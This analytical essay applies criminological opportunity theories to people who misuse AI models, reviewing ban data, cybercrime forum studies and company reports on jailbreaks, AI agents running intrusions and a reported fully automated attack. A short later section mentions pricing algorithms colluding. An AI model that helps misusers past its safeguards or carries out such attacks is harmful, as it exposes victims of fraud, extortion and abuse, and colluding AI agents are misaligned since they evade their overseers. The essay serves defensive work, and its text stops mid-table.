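# Modeling realistic misusers of AI with opportunity theories of crime

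## What are opportunity theories of crime, and how do they apply to AI misuse?

Opportunity theories of crime explain crime by the situations that make it easy, safe and rewarding. Opportunity theorists ask why a particular crime happened where and when it did, and what would have hindered it. Much of criminology is instead about why certain people become offenders, and focuses on upbringing, poverty or personality. Opportunity theorists developed their ideas from the 1970s onwards by studying burglary, car theft and vandalism, and researchers have since applied them to online fraud and hacking. Applying them to people who use AI models to cause harm is newer.

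A misuser is a person or group trying to use an AI model to cause harm. Developers' safeguards against misusers include training models to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts, and banning some of them. Misusers try to bypass these safeguards with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help the safeguards should have blocked. Developers can seldom rule out jailbreaks, but they can raise the jailbreak cost, which is the money, time and skill needed to obtain a working one.

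It is much harder to say how everybody else will respond when jailbreaks take more effort. Suppose a jailbreak that used to take an hour now takes a week. Somebody who wanted to frighten an ex-partner with a fake recording may give up on the first evening. A fraud gang that employs a programmer may treat the week of work as an ordinary business expense. Another misuser doesn't need the jailbreak, because an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run without the developer's supervision) does the job nearly as well. The amount of harm prevented by the same improvement therefore depends on who is trying to misuse the model and what else they could do.

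### From routine activities to crime scripts

Routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed in 1979, holds that a crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian. The College of Policing's *What is situational crime prevention?* (2022), a short guide for British police, counts locks as guardians alongside officers and security guards. Cohen and Felson used the theory to explain why burglary of American homes rose sharply in the 1960s and 1970s. Burglary could rise even if no more people were inclined to burgle, because households had bought light electronic goods that a thief could carry off and sell, and more women were going out to work, which left more houses empty.

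An AI model can change the mix in a similar way. A fraudster who writes poor German has few suitable targets in Germany. Using a model to write the letters gives the fraudster more targets, even if the fraudster is no more inclined to commit fraud than before and Germans are no more gullible.

Cohen and Felson took the motivated offender for granted, while Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke described how that offender decides. In their rational choice perspective, people turn to crime to satisfy ordinary wants, and they pick whatever means seem to offer the best return for the least effort and risk. *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions* (Cornish and Clarke, 2003) distinguishes involvement decisions from event decisions. Involvement decisions are about whether to use criminal means at all, and moral scruples have most of their effect at this stage. Event decisions are about how,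 when and against whom to act, and by then the offender is mostly thinking about practicalities.

AI developers mainly deal with misusers' event decisions, which are choices about how to carry out a particular crime. By the time someone asks a model for a fake invoice, they have usually settled on fraud, so a lecture from the model comes too late to dissuade them. But Cornish and Clarke accept that a blatant opportunity can give someone the idea of committing a first offence, and a model that readily helps could presumably do the same.

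Most crimes also take several steps. In *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994), Cornish borrowed the idea of a script from cognitive science, where it meant a person's knowledge of how to carry out a routine, such as entering a restaurant, waiting for a table, ordering, eating, paying and leaving. A crime script is the ordered steps an offender must complete to commit a particular crime. The script for a mugging on the underground begins with preparations outside the station. The mugger then enters, waits for the right conditions or creates them, approaches the victim, takes the property and escapes. Each step has its own requirements, such as a tool, an accomplice or a quiet platform, and the crime can fail at any step.

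Cornish wanted each crime script to cover a narrow type of crime. A joyrider and a thief who exports cars both steal cars, but they want different vehicles for different reasons, and a measure that stops one may not hinder the other.

Crime scripts suit AI misuse because a model often helps with only part of a crime. A phishing fraud, in which a false message tricks people into handing over their passwords, needs a list of addresses, a convincing text, a web page to collect the passwords and a way to turn them into cash. A model can write the text in seconds, but a gang still earns nothing if it cannot turn the passwords into cash. Agents, which are AI systems that take actions on their own, can take over more of the steps. This gives safeguards more points at which to stop the crime, but also makes each safeguard failure more harmful. *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, from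 the British government's AI Security Institute, describes much the same method, in which researchers sort malicious uses into domains and then look for the stages at which AI could most improve a criminal's chances.

Cornish points out that police, whose job is detection, may learn a great deal about how thieves disguise stolen cars but collect much less of the information that would help prevent the theft. AI developers have a similar blind spot because they see a user's prompts but rarely what the user did before or after.

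### Five ways to change a situation

Situational crime prevention, the practical branch of this work, means reducing a specific crime by changing the situation in which people commit it. Clarke championed the approach as head of a research unit at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. By 1992 Clarke had a list of 12 techniques, each of which raised the effort or risk of a crime or cut its reward. The list grew to 16 in 1997, with a new heading for removing excuses. In 2003 Cornish and Clarke extended it to 25 and added a heading for reducing provocations.

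The headings apply fairly easily to computers. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (Ife, Davies and colleagues, 2019) compares passwords and firewalls to locks and fences, and regular software updates to keeping a street well maintained. The table below applies the headings to AI models, with everyday examples from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*.

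| Change to the situation | Everyday example | AI safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | Steering column locks | Trained refusals and filters, which force a misuser to find a jailbreak |
| Increase the risks | Neighbourhood watch | Monitoring, identity checks and account bans |
| Reduce the rewards | Unmarked bullion trucks | Leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that a jailbreak yields less; watermarks on generated images |
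| Reduce provocations | Efficient queues and polite service | Courteous refusals that offer a lawful alternative |
| Remove excuses | Rental agreements | Usage policies and on-screen warnings |

Some of these safeguards could fit in more than one row. For example, an account ban is a real risk to a misuser who would lose a paid subscription under a verified name, but it adds only a little effort for one who can open a new account in two minutes.

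The rewards row is difficult because rewards depend on what the misuser wants. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 40* lists excitement, revenge and the respect of peers as rewards of crime, along with material gain. A visible watermark makes a fake video useless to a swindler who needs the victim to believe it, but does little against a pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate, since the humiliation does not depend on fooling anyone.

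Cornish and Clarke think some of the five headings matter more than others. Effort, risk and reward matter for every kind of offender, including committed "predatory" offenders with few scruples and some experience. Removing excuses works mainly on "mundane" offenders, who are basically law-abiding but cheat on their expenses or drive home drunk while telling themselves that it hardly counts. An on-screen warning might stop a job applicant from asking a model for a forged reference, but it will not stop a ransomware gang.

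Cornish and Clarke added the provocations heading in response to criticism from the psychologist Richard Wortley, who had argued that a situation can supply the motive for a crime as well as the opportunity. They accept this for prisons and other harsh places that people cannot leave, but doubt that it explains much crime elsewhere. Wortley also warned that conspicuous, heavy-handed security may challenge a committed offender to try harder. This seems more relevant to AI, because some people treat a model's refusal as a puzzle to solve.

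### Displacement and diffusion of benefits

If a developer blocks one route, misusers may take another. Criminologists call this displacement. On the definition that Hesseling, in *Displacement*, takes from earlier work, offenders displace when they change their behaviour, while still breaking the law, in order to get round a preventive measure or other unfavourable conditions. Crime can move in six ways, and each has a plausible AI version:

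- To another place: a misuser whom one company has banned opens an account with a competitor.
- To another time: a misuser waits for the next model release and hopes that its safeguards have fresh gaps.
- To another target: a fraudster finds that filters catch messages aimed at bank customers, and goes after people looking for flats.
- To another method: a harasser who cannot get abusive messages out of a model writes them by hand.
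- To another offence: a misuser who fails to obtain working malware takes up romance scams.
- To another offender: a developer shuts out the seller of an AI scam service, and a rival picks up the customers.

Ife and colleagues propose defining an online place, or "cyberplace", by its location, state and function. For AI misuse, the natural unit of place is a model on a particular service, because the same model may have strict safeguards on one website and almost none on another.

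Offenders can also combine these moves. When police put pressure on two streets in Amsterdam, an ethnographer cited by Hesseling saw drug dealers change their hours and locations and also adopt disguises and foreign languages. Such combinations make displacement hard to measure. A developer that sees fewer harmful requests after a crackdown cannot tell from its own logs whether misusers gave up or moved to a competitor. Hesseling points out that researchers may also mistake an unrelated rise in crime near a protected area for displacement.

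Some critics of situational prevention regard displacement as inevitable. Geoffrey Barnes traces this belief to "hydraulic" theories, in which offenders feel something close to a compulsion and so will commit another crime if one is blocked. The rational choice perspective instead predicts that offenders will switch when the alternative is familiar and offers a similar return for similar trouble, and that otherwise many will not. The evidence, at least offline, favours the rational choice view. A 2008 review, summarised by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, found displacement in 26 per cent of the instances in which researchers had looked for it.

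Displaced crime need not be as bad as the original, though critics in the hydraulic tradition also assume that it is. A misuser's substitute is the next-best way to reach the same criminal end, such as another model, a bought service or a method without AI. Misusers may do much less damage if safeguards push them onto a clumsy substitute. Uplift is the difference between the harm a person can do with a model and the harm the same person can do with the best substitute. Where uplift is close to zero, even a perfect safeguard would prevent almost no harm.

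A measure can also reduce crime beyond the targets it protects, which is called a diffusion of benefits. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes versions of it for neighbouring areas, other targets, other times and other types of crime. In an early case, New York's subway police grew from 1,219 officers to more than 3,100 in April 1965, and the extra officers patrolled stations and trains between eight in the evening and four in the morning. Robberies fell sharply by day as well as by night, although researchers had expected robbers to switch to the daytime. The effect wore off after about eight months.

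In an AI version, a developer tightens its filters against malware requests without announcing what the filters cover. Misusers notice more refusals, conclude that somebody is watching, and ask for less help with fraud as well. The subway case suggests that they would eventually find out which requests are not being watched.

### Skill, effort, motive and alternatives

Four attributes of a misuser follow from this body of theory.

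Skill is what the misuser can already do without the model's help. The concept comes from crime scripts, in which each step has its own requirements. Cornish observed that beginners tend to have poorly worked-out scripts, while experienced offenders have fallbacks ready for the obstacles they expect. Offenders also develop their scripts by overcoming obstacles, so a persistent misuser who eventually gets past a safeguard may end up more capable than before.

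Effort means the time, money and trouble the misuser is willing to put in. This attribute belongs to situational crime prevention, where an extra obstacle helps only if overcoming it takes more effort than the offender is willing to make.

Motive, meaning what the misuser wants and how badly, comes from the rational choice perspective. Situational prevention doesn't try to change motive, but Cornish insisted that its direction and strength matter, because nobody can identify the right script without knowing what the crime is for.

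Alternatives are the substitutes available to the misuser. This concept also comes from the rational choice perspective, which Cornish and Clarke extended in 1987 to explain displacement. They argued that offenders compare crimes by their "choice-structuring properties", which are the payoffs, the risks, and the expertise, equipment and partners each crime requires.

Routine activity theory doesn't add a fifth attribute, because it describes the offender only as motivated. It is useful as a reminder that even a skilled, determined misuser needs a victim within reach and no one in a position to stop them.

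These attributes interact, and the availability of alternatives can make the others irrelevant. Suppose a fraudster would earn $500 a month more with a leading model than with a free open-weight one. If keeping a jailbreak working costs $300 a month, the fraudster will pay it, but at $600 the fraudster will switch to the open-weight model. Raising the cost from $600 to $6,000 would look like a tenfold improvement in the leading model's security, but it wouldn't affect this fraudster's choice.

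### Objections to the theories

Critics most often complain that the concepts are vague. Steinmetz (2025), in *Routine Activities Theory?*, questions whether routine activity theory is much use as a causal theory of victimisation, partly because its original statement leaves too much unspecified. For example, when a fraudster jailbreaks a model to write a scam message to a pensioner, the "suitable target" might be the pensioner or the model. The "guardian" might be the filter, the developer's monitoring staff, the pensioner's bank or a suspicious relative. The theory predicts very little about AI misuse until someone chooses among these options.

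Situational prevention has a separate category for facilitators, the items an offender needs for a specific crime, such as a gun for an armed robbery. An AI model fits this category better than it fits among the targets. The pensioner is then the target, and the developer's safeguards resemble controls on gun sales.

Crime scripts have drawn similar criticism from people who use them. Ekblom and Gill (2015), in *Rewriting the Script*, find the concept's foundation in cognitive science rather unclear, and too narrow for the research that now relies on it, but they want to repair the concept and keep it. Cornish had meant the script more modestly, as a way to make analysts write down every step, including the ones offenders forget to mention. Cornish and Clarke similarly defend the rational choice perspective as a "good-enough" theory with a practical purpose. That defence holds for someone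 deciding where to put an obstacle, but it is much weaker for someone forecasting how much the obstacle will reduce fraud, because that forecast needs measurements the theory cannot supply.

A different objection is that offenders do not calculate. Many act in anger or on impulse, and few know their real chances of arrest. Defenders of the rational choice perspective concede most of this, and claim only that offenders weigh what they notice, using rules of thumb and poor information. Cornish and Clarke add that a crime may look impulsive because the observer missed an earlier decision. For example, a thief may have decided long ago to steal from unlocked cars, and then happen to pass one. This argument is plausible, but it makes the perspective hard to refute, and Cornish and Clarke admit that the perspective tends to force every case to fit.

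Because misusers' rationality is bounded, they respond to how hard they think it is to jailbreak a model's safeguards, which may differ from how hard it actually is. A person who believes the filters are unbeatable may give up after one refusal, even when a working jailbreak is easy to find. Someone who overrates their own ability may spend weeks attempting a jailbreak that is beyond them.

The last major objection is that opportunity theorists neglect why people offend. If poverty, trauma or hatred drives someone towards crime, a better lock does not remove that motive. *Modes of Prevention* (2026), by the Police Foundation, a British think tank on policing, keeps the situational measures and adds three other approaches: stronger legal deterrence, long-term work on propensities such as stress and poor skills, and efforts to build social ties. Cornish and Clarke reply that changing motives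 is slow and difficult, that others are already working on it, and that a practical programme does better to concentrate on what it can alter. The Police Foundation itself accepts that better home and vehicle security probably caused the large falls in burglary and vehicle crime since the mid-1990s.

The division of labour suits an AI developer well, since it can rebuild a filter but can do little about a user's upbringing. But the objection still has some force for the most determined misusers, who want the same thing after a refusal as before it. The situational approach offers no way to make them want it less. Governments have other tools for that, and a developer's safeguards can't replace them.

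### When the AI system is the offender

Some recent criminology concerns AI systems that themselves behave badly, rather than people who misuse them. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, starts from an existing division of AI crime into crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI. Misuse belongs in the first category, although a misuser who jailbreaks a model also attacks it. Campedelli is more interested in AI agents that interact with one another without a human in between. For instance, pricing algorithms have colluded in real markets.

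Campedelli asks whether theories of human crime will explain the conduct of AI agents. The question is reasonable, because Cornish and Clarke built their theory around people with ordinary wants and limited patience, and nobody has shown that an AI agent weighs effort and risk as a burglar does. But when a person uses an agent to commit fraud, opportunity theories still apply to that person, who wants the money and can decide that the fraud is not worth the trouble.

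## Who misuses AI models, and how skilled are they?

Nobody has a complete list of the people who misuse AI models, but developers have records of the accounts they ban, researchers can read the forums where cybercriminals swap advice, and company investigators publish reports on the cases they find most striking. Nearly all the evidence is about hacking and online fraud, and it gives conflicting impressions of how skilled misusers are. The forums seem full of amateurs who benefit little from AI, whereas the company reports describe students and lone activists running campaigns that used to require a team of specialists.

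### The accounts Anthropic banned

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned from its Claude models for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards caught some of these accounts and Anthropic's investigators found others. The study included only accounts whose activity Anthropic knew in enough detail to sort into MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, so they aren't a random sample of the company's bans. The sample probably leaves out people who made two clumsy requests and gave up.

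Most of these misusers wanted help with preparation. About 69 per cent used Claude to develop tools, usually malware, and 84 per cent used it to avoid detection. Far fewer used it after breaking in. 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, used Claude for "lateral movement", or getting from one compromised computer to others on the same network.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up the threat the person poses (including their technical skill), how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their components, so a zero on any one of them makes the total zero. With addition, for example, a person who has built working malware but has no known victim still gets a fairly high score. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.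 Anthropic can use it to decide which accounts to worry about, but not to measure the harm done.

Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from about 33 per cent to 56 per cent. Guru and colleagues think AI is making sophisticated operations easier, though they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also point to a fall in requests for tool development (12 per cent) and phishing (8.6 per cent), and a rise in requests for two things a hacker normally does after getting in, looking up the accounts on a network (8.9 per cent) and automated data theft (6.2 per cent).

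This only partly supports their view, because a company that gets better at spotting work inside a victim's network will also find more of it. They also write that more people are using AI for cyber operations. That may well be true, but we can't infer it from a change in shares within a selected set of accounts.

Technical skill was a surprisingly poor guide to the rest of the risk score. The correlation between the two was only 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one, so differences in skill account for roughly 8 per cent (the square of 0.28) of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques a person used was an equally poor guide, with a correlation of 0.27. It also didn't matter whether people reached Claude through the chat website, a programming interface or Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs. Eighty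 per cent of them used Claude Code.

The highest scorer was GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for the group behind an espionage campaign that the company exposed in November 2025. It scored the full 100 points with 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts used. Unlike those accounts, the group had built software around Claude Code that let the model carry out large parts of the operation without waiting for instructions. Guru and colleagues conclude that this kind of orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk misusers from low-risk ones. But orchestrating AI agents also takes technical skill, at least until someone makes the software available for others to download.

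For statistical reasons too, skill could matter a good deal more among misusers in general than the 0.28 correlation among these 832 suggests. If Anthropic notices only people who are obviously skilled or who ask for something obviously dangerous, its data will leave out amateurs with feeble requests. Those amateurs combine low skill with low risk, so leaving them out weakens the correlation. Anthropic also has to guess a person's skill mostly from their use of Claude, and errors in that guess would normally push the correlation towards zero.

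### What forum users get out of AI

The amateurs missing from the ban data are easier to find on cybercrime forums. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched a Cambridge University collection of more than 100 million posts for AI-related terms. They found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025.

Hughes and colleagues chose 3,203 of these discussions for close reading. They drew 300 at random and another 300 from across the range of topics, then used an open-weight model to pick 2,603 that seemed to be about coding with AI. The discussions picked by the model were longer and more impressive than the rest, and the researchers warn that they would have been thoroughly misleading on their own. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

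They found that low-skill users got little benefit from AI. A beginning attacker can already download or buy a tested script, which usually works better than what they can get from a chatbot. Beginners who do get a chatbot to write code are stuck when it breaks, because they can't tell which part is wrong. When one forum user posted a do-it-yourself recipe for hiding malware from antivirus software, another replied that if this was the next generation of malware, threat analysts would only need to work an hour a day.

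Experienced programmers found AI useful mainly as a quicker way to do what they had done before, such as searching for error messages and copying code from websites. Many of their success stories came from lawful day jobs and hobby projects. Hughes and colleagues saw no credible account of anyone using AI to find a new vulnerability.

They are similarly unimpressed by "dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertise as built for crime. Forum users were excited about these products and constantly asked for free access, but hardly anyone described doing anything useful with them. People claiming to have developed one well-known product admitted it was just an unrestricted chatbot and that a ChatGPT jailbreak would work at least as well.

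But from late 2024, users also complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and stopped working within a week or even a few days. Many turned to jailbreaks for open-weight models running on their own computers. Those jailbreaks keep working because nobody updates the model, but the models were slower, needed expensive hardware and gave worse answers. Hughes and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of the AI industry, regard this as compelling evidence that safeguards hinder beginners who want to commit cybercrime on a large scale. The evidence is complaints rather than crime figures, so it shows that safeguards annoy beginners and slow them down, but not how many crimes they prevent.

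AI made more difference in dull, high-volume schemes that depended on automation long before chatbots existed. Forum users filled websites with generated articles to earn advertising money, ran social media bots, sold generated e-books, and wrote messages for romance scams. Few of these schemes require much technical skill, but they do require patience. Users still had to edit the output and space out their posts so that platforms wouldn't notice the automation, and many of the schemes earned only a few hundred dollars a week.

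An image generator with weak safeguards can let many people with no skill make abusive images. In 2023, one forum user was selling fake nude pictures of any woman the customer chose, at a dollar each. Hughes and colleagues infer from such services that making the pictures still took some expertise, since otherwise customers would have made their own. But in early 2026, the image generator Grok, which is built into the social network X, let untrained users produce sexualised images of real people in large numbers.

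### What changed on the forums in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads, and read a new sample of 575. From January onwards, forum users adopted Claude for coding on a large scale, at about the same time as lawful programmers. They mostly used it for the ordinary programming an illegal business needs, such as building its website, and much less for malware.

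Use of AI changed a lot, but the skill required doesn't seem to have fallen much. Newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of the models, and complaints about messy, unmaintainable AI-written code became far more common. Jailbreaks were still in demand but had become more elaborate, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to developers' fairly successful efforts to block them. People mostly used agents for administrative chores and running bots.

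AI didn't make many forum users rich either. A typical poster announced that they had finished a piece of software with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. In a typical thread about personal finances, people described taking low-paid manual jobs to top up their income from fraud.

### More skilled company

The forums in that collection are open to anyone, so skilled criminals may be talking elsewhere. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) cover some of those other places in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*. They worked with Flare Systems, which monitors criminal forums, including ones that admit members only by invitation or after vetting. From 12,707 threads dated January to July 2025, they kept 163 that dealt with malicious uses of AI.

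Each conversation was rated for the technical knowledge its participants showed. In 40 per cent, nobody seemed to know more than an ordinary chatbot user. In 28 per cent, participants could discuss the strengths and flaws of particular AI features and suggest fixes. In the remaining 32 per cent, they showed mastery of AI systems and the hardware and software behind them.

The ratings apply to threads, and a single thread can contain one expert and 20 novices, so the ratings do not mean that a third of misusers are experts. Two sampling choices also raise the apparent level of skill. Two of the vetted forums, XSS and Exploit.in, supplied 73 of the 163 threads, and Dupont and colleagues left out discussions of sexual images, which came mainly from low-level forums.

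Even so, they judged that AI use was still at the stage of experimental curiosity. Posters thought AI was promising for scams but less so for writing malware. Experienced posters had doubts that a beginner might not think of. They assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic were watching their prompts and cooperating with the police, and suspected that AI tools made for criminals might be traps or might steal the data their users had stolen. The threads mentioned 27 criminal AI products, but only six came up more than twice, and users dismissed several as scams. These findings are well over a year old, and the models have improved greatly since.

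### What company investigators report

The company reports are more recent and more alarming. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its investigators write that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". They say they can no longer treat sophistication as a sign that a government is behind an operation.

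They also found that AI was acting more independently. In most of the cyber operations, AI agents did much of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. In November 2025, Anthropic had described this way of working in a single campaign that it suspected was state-sponsored. By September 2026, its investigators had seen it among every class of attacker they examined, and anyone could download free software that reproduces much of the setup.

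Two of the cases are particularly relevant to skill. In one, a lone French-speaking activist attacked political parties, media organisations and think tanks in Europe. In the other, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations. One of the group's automated workflows found more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in one month.

These few people achieved remarkable results, but none of them sounds like a beginner. The undergraduates were studying computing, and one had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The activist ran a purpose-built scanner and a framework for managing several AI agents. Claude no doubt helped, but a novice would probably not have known to ask for these tools. These cases show that AI lets a competent person do the work of a team, but they are much weaker evidence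 that it lets an incompetent person do the same.

Some of the extortionists in the same report come closer to that. Anthropic suspects they were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. They often gave the AI a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen password gave access to, and let it work out the rest. Very often they may not have understood the systems they were robbing. They still had to know how to get passwords and extort money, so the AI replaced some of the technical knowledge they needed but not the criminal experience.

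Anthropic measures uplift against having no AI rather than the best substitute, so this probably overstates the difference Claude itself made.

Google's investigators reported a further step in November. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an attack that Google believes ran from start to finish without human involvement. The attackers' software watched for security fixes to widely used programs, worked out which flaw each fix repaired, wrote code to exploit that flaw, and used it against organisations that hadn't yet installed the fix. Google stressed how little it takes to start using such systems and expects more attackers to adopt them.

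Google didn't identify the attackers, so outsiders can't say how skilled they were. Building the system presumably took considerable skill, but running a copy would take much less. Otto also reports that after developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most of them didn't work, and AI had probably written them. It seems that many people can now get a model to write an exploit, and that far fewer can tell whether it works.

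### Why the sources disagree

Each of these sources is open to some kinds of misuser and closed to others.

| Source | Who gets into it | Who is probably missing |
|---|---|---|
| Guru and colleagues | Hackers whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail | People who gave up early, hid well or used other models |
| Hughes and colleagues | People who post on open forums | Professionals, state hackers and anyone who keeps quiet |
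| Dupont and colleagues | People who post on open or vetted forums | Closed groups, state hackers and makers of sexual images |
| Anthropic, September report | The most notable cases the company found | Ordinary misusers |
| Otto on Google's November report | Attackers whom Google's investigators came across | Attackers whom no victim noticed |

Hughes and colleagues answer the complaint that they missed the professionals by pointing out that forum users love to show off and sell whatever they can. If AI had made hacking much easier, somebody would be selling guides and tools for it, and the researchers found almost none. This argument is persuasive for methods that are easy to copy and sell, but a gang that makes more money by keeping its method secret would not advertise it. Dupont and colleagues note that forum members do hold back their most valuable knowledge, and that an unknown number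 of posts come from undercover security analysts pretending to be criminals.

The company reports are biased in the other direction, and Anthropic acknowledges that its cases "aren't typical misuse". Estimating the average misuser from them would be like estimating the average burglar from newspaper stories about museum thefts. Hughes and colleagues also point out that security companies have a commercial reason to present small experiments as a major threat. AI developers' motives are more mixed, because reporting misuse shows that they are vigilant but also that criminals find their products useful.

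The May issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on break-ins that Google's Mandiant unit helped victims deal with, Google's own Gemini models, and the group's other research. Google therefore depends less than Anthropic on what misusers do with one company's product. But organisations that hire Mandiant probably have more money than most and face more serious attackers.

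The forum researchers and company investigators disagree partly because they ask different questions. The forum researchers mostly ask whether AI turns beginners into capable criminals, and conclude that it seldom does. Company investigators look at what the most capable misusers can now do, and conclude that a few people can do a great deal. Both conclusions can be right. Hughes and colleagues found that AI helps people who already have some skill, and the students and the activist in Anthropic's report fit that description.

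Timing explains some of the rest. The forum data end in July 2026, four months before Google reported an attack that ran without a human operator. If systems that can do this become as easy to use as the scripts beginners already download, the finding that beginners gain little will soon be out of date.

### Estimating the misusers nobody has caught

Criminologists have long had to deal with offenders who appear in no records, and one of their methods, capture-recapture, comes from ecology. To count the fish in a lake, an ecologist catches some, marks them and puts them back, then later makes a second catch and checks how many are marked. If a fifth are marked, the first catch probably contained about a fifth of the fish in the lake. Criminologists apply the same method to lists of offenders.

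Suppose that over the same six months one AI developer bans 200 fraudsters and another bans 150, and that 30 people are on both lists. The first developer has caught 30 of the second one's 150, or 20 per cent. If it catches 20 per cent of all fraudsters, its 200 bans imply that there are 1,000 of them. As a formula:

estimated total = (first list × second list) ÷ people on both lists = (200 × 150) ÷ 30 = 1,000

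The two lists together contain 320 different people, so about 680 fraudsters have escaped both developers.

The calculation depends on assumptions that mostly fail for AI misuse. One is that the developers can recognise the same person on both lists, but misusers open accounts under false names and often have several. If the developers recognised only 15 of the 30 people they had in common, the estimate would double to 2,000. Outsiders can't match the 832 accounts to another list because Anthropic anonymised them.

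The lists also have to be independent, so that being on one doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. But AI companies warn each other about misusers. If tip-offs raised the overlap from 30 people to 60 without changing the lists' lengths, the estimate would fall to 500. Displacement also breaks this assumption. A fraudster who moves to the second developer after the first bans them makes the overlap larger, and one who moves to an open-weight model makes it smaller.

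The most damaging assumption is that everybody is equally easy to catch. Suppose there are 1,000 misusers, 800 careless and 200 careful, and each developer has a 25 per cent chance of catching a careless one and a 1 per cent chance of catching a careful one. On average, each developer will ban 202 people, and about 50 will be on both lists. The formula then gives an estimate of 816, which is close to the number of careless misusers. The estimate leaves out nearly all of the careful ones, who are likely to include the most skilled. Someone who uses only open-weight models on their own computer cannot appear on either list.

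Finally, the method assumes that the population stays the same while the developers compile their lists. People start and stop misusing models all the time, and each new model may attract new misusers. If the two lists came from different months, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high.

Criminologists who have only one list can look at repeat arrests instead. If very few of the offenders on it have a second arrest, the police are probably missing most offenders. A developer could look at repeat bans in the same way, but false names are again a problem, and a ban also teaches people to hide better or drives them elsewhere. With some work, capture-recapture might give a developer a rough minimum for the number of careless misusers, but it can't be used to estimate the number of skilled ones.

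### The likely distribution of skill

Most misusers probably have little or no technical ability. They use AI to write scam messages, run bots, fill websites or make abusive images, and many give up when a model refuses. The evidence for this comes mainly from the open forums, but the other sources don't contradict it. The ban data and company reports were always unlikely to include such people, and even on the partly vetted forums that Dupont and colleagues studied, conversations at the lowest level were the most common.

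A smaller group can program, or at least understand what a program is doing. They can break a job into steps and notice when the model has made a mistake. They have probably gained the most from AI so far, because they know enough to use it well and previously lacked the time or colleagues to do more. The students and the activist are among the more skilled members of this group.

A small number of misusers are professional criminals and state hackers. Their skill doesn't seem to have changed much, but AI lets them work faster and on more targets at once. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. At that pace, a few dozen people could plausibly do more damage than many thousands of amateurs. Nobody has measured this, though, and it may well be false for harassment,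 since each amateur with an image generator can badly hurt somebody.

The tail is also getting harder to define by skill. A person who downloads a ready-made attack framework may be able to do what only an expert could two years ago, while knowing hardly more than before. So what misusers can do with the available tools matters more than what they know when a developer is deciding whom to defend against.

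The size of each group is unknown, as is the total number of misusers. The sources contain little information about the skill of people who misuse AI for anything other than hacking and fraud, or of those who use only open-weight models. It is also unclear whether beginners have started to get better results since July 2026. A developer could fairly easily find out what share of the least skilled misusers give up at once by counting the people in its logs who met a refusal and never tried again.

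## What do misusers want, and how hard will they try?

When a model refuses to help, one person may give up while another with the same skills keeps rewording the request for a week. Much of the difference comes from what they stand to gain, how soon they need it and whether they are afraid of getting caught. These factors depend on the crime, so situational prevention starts by choosing a specific crime.

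### One crime at a time

Misusers who look alike in a developer's logs may be committing different crimes, as Cornish's joyriders and car exporters do. Suppose three people ask a model for a fake nude picture of a real person. A pupil wants to humiliate a classmate, a trader wants to sell the picture to a customer, and a blackmailer plans to demand money from the person in it. A limit of five pictures a day would ruin the trader's business but wouldn't stop the pupil, who needs only one. A bank that freezes suspicious transfers might stop the blackmailer, but it wouldn't affect the pupil, who isn't asking for money.

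Misusers differ too much to be treated as one group when deciding what to do about them. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a studio that ran deceptive dating apps, a Chinese police unit that tracked dissidents, and a group in Yemen that test-fired a guided rocket. An average of how hard these people try would not accurately describe any of them.

Working crime by crime is slow, and a developer can't write a script for everything people might do with a general-purpose model. The developer also has to apply many of its safeguards to all users. A sensible compromise is to write scripts for the most common and most harmful crimes, then look for steps that several of them share, such as opening accounts in bulk.

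### Motives and persistence

Someone whose request has been refused has to decide whether to try again. Suppose another evening's work has a one in ten chance of producing a working jailbreak. If success is worth $20 to a curious student, the evening is worth $2 on average, and the student would be better off doing something else. For a gang that would earn $5,000 more from a jailbreak than from its current method, the same evening is worth $500. Delay and the fear of getting caught reduce both figures, but by different amounts.

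The table compares five common motives. Most of the entries are inferences from reported cases, not measurements.

| Motive | Value of success | Tolerance for delay | Fear of getting caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Low, apart from the fun of beating the safeguard | Minutes for most people, weeks for those who enjoy the puzzle | Low, since they seldom think they are doing wrong, though they may not want to lose an account |
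| Sexual gratification or harassment | Slight for a casual user, very high for someone fixated on one person | Minutes or months, for the same reason | Low where others do it openly, higher if the victim could identify them |
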